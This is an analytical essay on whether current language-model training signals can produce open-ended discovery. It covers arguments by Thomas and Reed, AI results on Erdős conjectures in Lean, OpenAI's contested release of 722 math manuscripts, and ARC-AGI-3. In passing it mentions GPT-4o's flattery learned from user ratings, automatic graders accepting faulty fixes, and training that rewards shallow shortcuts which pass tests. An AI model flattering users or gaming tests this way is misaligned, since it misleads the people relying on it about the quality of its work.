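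Solving an open-ended problem sometimes means replacing the question. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled. Einstein's theory of relativity removed the need for an ether and replaced the question, so a checker built for the original question would not have rewarded it. An unsolved conjecture with a proof checker can be extremely hard, but it isn't open-ended in this sense. Most of the recent successes of language models are on problems with a checker.

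### Errors that a system cannot express

Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that training on today's error signals can't produce general intelligence, however much data and computation developers add. He builds on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations that their observations don't imply, and then try hard to refute their guesses. He also draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who adds that a good explanation is hard to vary, because changing any part of it would spoil its account of what people observe.

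Thomas sorts errors by how a system could find or correct them. An explicit error shows up as a failure, such as a false statement. An implicit error is a flaw in the system's methods or internal picture of the world that has not yet caused a failure. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes has an implicit error, which becomes explicit when it uses the same method to reduce 26/63 to 2/3. An error is unreachable if none of the hypotheses available to the system can express the correction. For example, a calculator that can only work from left to right gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, and no number of worked examples will get it to 14, because it has no procedure for multiplying first.

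Thomas thinks language models resemble the calculator. Once engineers have fixed the architecture, the vocabulary and the maximum length of the context, the model can only ever be one member of a fixed family of probability distributions:

$$\mathcal{H} = \{\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

Pretraining, SFT and RLHF change θ, which selects a different member of the family. Sampling more or longer text changes only how the program draws from the current member. Thomas accepts that a new architecture or an external memory would enlarge the family, but he credits the engineers for that. A general intelligence would have to notice that its hypotheses were inadequate and add better ones.

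He also argues that passive observation leaves causes undetermined, which is a standard result in statistics. Suppose a barometer reads low on half of all days, and a storm follows on 80 per cent of those days and 20 per cent of the others. The records would look the same whether the low needle caused the storms or low air pressure caused both, so no method that uses only the records can tell which is true. Pushing the needle down by hand would separate the two cases, because the chance of a storm would then be 80 per cent if the needle caused storms and 50 per cent if air pressure did.

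### Does a fixed architecture mean fixed hypotheses?

The family of distributions is fixed, as Thomas says, but that excludes very little. Softmax gives every token some probability, so any conjecture that fits into the context has a probability above zero, whatever the parameters are. Correcting an error is strictly impossible only if no text that fits into the context can state the correction. In practice, it matters far more whether the model would generate the conjecture within a realistic number of tries and then identify it as worth keeping.

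The comparison with a calculator also fails once a model has tools. With a programming tool, a model can write a new procedure and run it, which a left-to-right calculator can't do. In a proof language, it can define an object that nobody has defined before and prove things about it. The model writes these programs and definitions itself, although Thomas would reply that engineers supplied the tool. People also extend what they can think about with notation and instruments that others invented.

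The barometer argument applies to records that contain no experiments. But a pretraining corpus includes many reports by people who changed something and wrote down what happened, and a model that edits one line of a program and reruns the tests is running an experiment itself. So we can't infer from the statistical result how much a language model can learn about causes from text and tools.

The argument still holds for what training selects. Writing a new idea in its context does not change a model's parameters, which was also Byrnes's point about correcting beliefs. Only training can make the idea permanent, and training keeps what lowers the loss or raises the reward. If a model finds a better way to frame a problem halfway through a rollout but the final answer scores no higher, the error signal does not reflect the improvement, so nothing in it makes the update favour the new framing.

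Thomas uses the term "borrowed intelligence" to explain why language models nevertheless seem to create knowledge. The person in the conversation thinks of the questions, notices the mistakes and builds on the replies that work. People also publish the successful conversations and forget the others. On this account, the insight comes from the person, so a model working alone should produce much less of it.

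### When a shortcut earns the same reward

Another worry is that outcome rewards may not favour methods that carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a model can solve programming tasks either by matching each one to a familiar template or by working out what the program has to do. If both methods pass 90 per cent of the training tests, they earn the same average advantage, so training does not systematically reinforce one over the other. On unfamiliar tasks, template matching might pass 10 per cent of the time and analysis 80 per cent, but this difference does not affect the rewards because those tasks are not in the training set.

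Training can favor the template even when the general method scores better. If the model tries the general method in one rollout out of 1,000, hardly any group of eight rollouts includes it, while almost every group includes the template. Each time the template passes, the model becomes more likely to use it, which can make the general method even rarer. This may partly explain why a model can excel at programming contests yet leave obvious faults in a large codebase.

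Developers can choose training problems on which the shortcut fails. This worked when Krishnamurthy and colleagues mixed problems that suited different methods, and when Lin and colleagues varied the instructions. Both results suggest that reliance on shortcuts depends heavily on the training problems and isn't a fixed property of the loss. But the models in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study never discovered a method missing from the demonstrations, so the demonstrations have to include the general method. Developers also have to guess where the shortcut will fail, which is harder for problems they don't understand well.

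### Practice, deployment and piecemeal skills

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks the useful error signal doesn't exist inside a laboratory. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) He thinks models get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks the only source of practice is slow, expensive use in the real world. He therefore disputes the idea that AI systems that automate AI research will soon become superhuman at everything else.

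Reed's main evidence is the difference between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. Code is both, which is why models are so good at it. For closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, the corpus has only advice and commentary. Reed says training on this is like training a chess program on commentary without the games. He doubts that better learning algorithms would help, because even a very efficient learner can't learn from data that nobody has recorded.

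He also doubts that developers can simulate what's missing. A laboratory can't grade a task it doesn't understand, and he notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that SWE-bench's automatic graders accept. He argues that market data don't exist until people make their choices, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

A proof checker supplies a signal inside the data centre, much as tests do for code, so success in mathematics doesn't refute this. A better objection is that a model might learn from checkable problems how to investigate unfamiliar ones, and then need only a little experience of each new task. Reed answers that nobody could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to compare them on. That seems too strong, since developers can train on some fields and test on others that already have data.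 Reed's point does suggest that they should be less confident about fields without data.

For the argument to hold, feedback from deployment would also have to be more reliable than it is. Deployment brings in problems that no researcher would have thought of in a laboratory, but somebody still has to turn what happens into a score, and users can reward the wrong thing. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery came from users in real conversations.

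Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that researchers who want a model to handle a particular programming language or a niche in finance may have to find or generate data for it, clean the data and remove duplicates. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise. People learn to do such things from far less text and practice. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, in which one engineer spends about a week on each and repairs one observed failure.

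This labour is evidence that transfer is limited, but it doesn't show that there is none. A skill that transfers well enough for a benchmark may still need a lot of work before it is reliable enough for customers to pay for. Building environments is also largely software engineering, which models increasingly do themselves. And a model that Ren and colleagues trained on a simple arithmetic game got better at science questions. Ng himself expects progress to stay rapid through piecemeal work and the limited generalisation that models do show.

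### Sixty-eight open conjectures

The best-controlled test on unsolved problems comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems, and Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues them. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

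A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A program called Comparator checked that the submission proved exactly the stated conjecture, assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and passed at every step when the proof was rerun from scratch. The models worked alone and without internet access, but they had an offline library of 476,000 papers. Each conjecture had a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

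A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Its successes across all attempts were:

| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
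| Infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Graphs that avoid a smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The problem in the first row dates from 1931. The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22. Astra's proof shows that no fixed fraction works, so the conjecture is false.

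These results count against the simplest form of borrowed intelligence, because nobody guided the model between the statement and the proof. They also avoid the bias toward published successes, because Bloom fixed the list beforehand and the paper reports the failures. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. But a person still chose the questions, and Lean gave precise feedback on every step the model submitted.

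The test can underrate a model that finds an argument but can't formalise it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's library. The list has also changed quickly. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release from OpenAI (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

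### Who checked the 722 manuscripts?

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. These figures don't give a success rate, because a group can cover more than one problem and OpenAI chose which results to include.

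The checking was uneven, with Lean proofs covering about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results came out without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs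 that Lean hasn't checked.

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of ten OpenAI results. A Lean proof may also not match the paper released with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

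Readers had more trouble with the writing than with the logic. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of the texts AI rubbish, and reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at did cite other mathematicians better. One would expect poor explanations if the reward depended only on whether a proof was correct. But OpenAI hasn't said what reward it used, and a model not trained or asked to explain its proofs clearly might write the same way for other reasons.

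Later claims have been harder to assess. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the output for two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The Hindustan Times article says OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so the proof can't yet be counted as evidence.

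### Work that only experts can judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In July 2025, OpenAI gave a model a test based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Three former medallists graded its written proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports OpenAI's claim that this was a general-purpose model without specific training for the Olympiad. If so, its training had carried over to long proofs in prose. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that the obstacle to training on such proofs directly is that nobody can hire enough people to grade them.

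The First Proof project has since organised a more demanding test. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research, and each has a short proof that its contributor never published. In the second round, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing their source, with two or three referees for each submission. They assessed correctness, novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade.

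That is a strong result on work without a fixed checker, although the contributors had already found the right questions and knew that each had a short answer. Agents did worse when they also had to carry out the research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the two results and rejected both. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

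The difference is consistent with training having improved skills that developers can check automatically, such as running code, more than judgement about what an experiment shows. But two case studies can't establish this. The models in them are also older than Astra, and an author may judge an agent's paper harshly when comparing it with their own.

### Goals that nobody states

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what it is supposed to do. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored about half a per cent. In September, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent using its standard harness, the software that relays the game to the model and the model's actions to the game.

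This is good evidence against the claim that models can do only what they have practised in detail. The foundation ran the games itself and kept the scored set out of public view. But each game's designer set its goal, and a program can score progress toward it. A player would get no points for deciding that the game was badly designed and inventing a better one.

The Erdős test has the same limit. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematicians value a proof that one conjecture implies another, more famous one, and often treat it as settling the matter, but their checker gives no credit for it. Where Erdős had left a problem vague, Bloom himself reformulated it before any model started, choosing the version that best captured its spirit. He also did some reformulating afterwards, when he recast Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which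 he found more natural.

They write that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who has written that in his own work, discovering what a crucial lemma should state is often much harder than proving it. Any long proof requires some of this discovery, since the model has to invent its own intermediate statements, so a model that proves a hard theorem has shown a limited ability to find good questions.

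Models may also be choosing larger questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. Even if the mathematicians are right, a training signal for good questions would be hard to build, because the value of a question may become clear only after other people have worked on it for years, whereas a program can check a proof on the day it appears.

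### What produced the successes?

None of this shows which error signal produced these results. The laboratories don't publish the training data, rewards or number of rollouts behind their strongest models. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training the model behind the Navier-Stokes result on 28 August 2026, and the solution appeared on 8 September. Outsiders don't know what the model trained on in those eleven days, what it started from, or whether the rewards included Lean proofs, expert grades or something new. If OpenAI used a method unlike those in the earlier sections, we would learn little from the result about next-token prediction, SFT or RLHF.

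When a model searches through many attempts at the time of use, it is harder to tell how much of its success comes from training. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the key idea on each try, and a checker recognises it. In 3,000 tries, the model has a 95 per cent chance of success. A model with a 1 in 100 chance per try needs only 300 tries for the same result. The published proof looks the same in both cases, although training has made one model ten times as likely as the other to produce the idea on each try.

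The amount of search varies widely. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the Navier-Stokes solution took about 88 hours, plus another 17 for formalisation and verification. That effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all the results in the October release came from one agent answering one prompt, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. This makes massive search a less likely explanation for the October results, though three hours is still enough time to try and abandon many ideas.

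ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner example. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on a second, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context. ARC Prize ran the same model on both harnesses on the same day, so the 37-point difference came from the software around the model.

Unreported failures add to the uncertainty. OpenAI put the computing cost of its ten August results at around $2,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket. Failed attempts don't make a proof less valid, but they matter for estimating what the model had learned.

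A solution may also draw on other people's work. GPT-5 found solutions to ten Erdős problems in the existing literature, and in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly claimed that it had solved ten open problems, according to SiliconANGLE. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier-Stokes allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Yet some solutions seem to go beyond retrieving existing work. Quanta Magazine describes one from before August 2026 that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

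To separate these influences, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on different error signals, then give them the same open problems and search budget. The testing would be affordable, since Epoch's main run of Astra on the 68 conjectures cost roughly $20,000. The training would cost far more, and for the strongest models, only the laboratories have the base models and the records of their later training.
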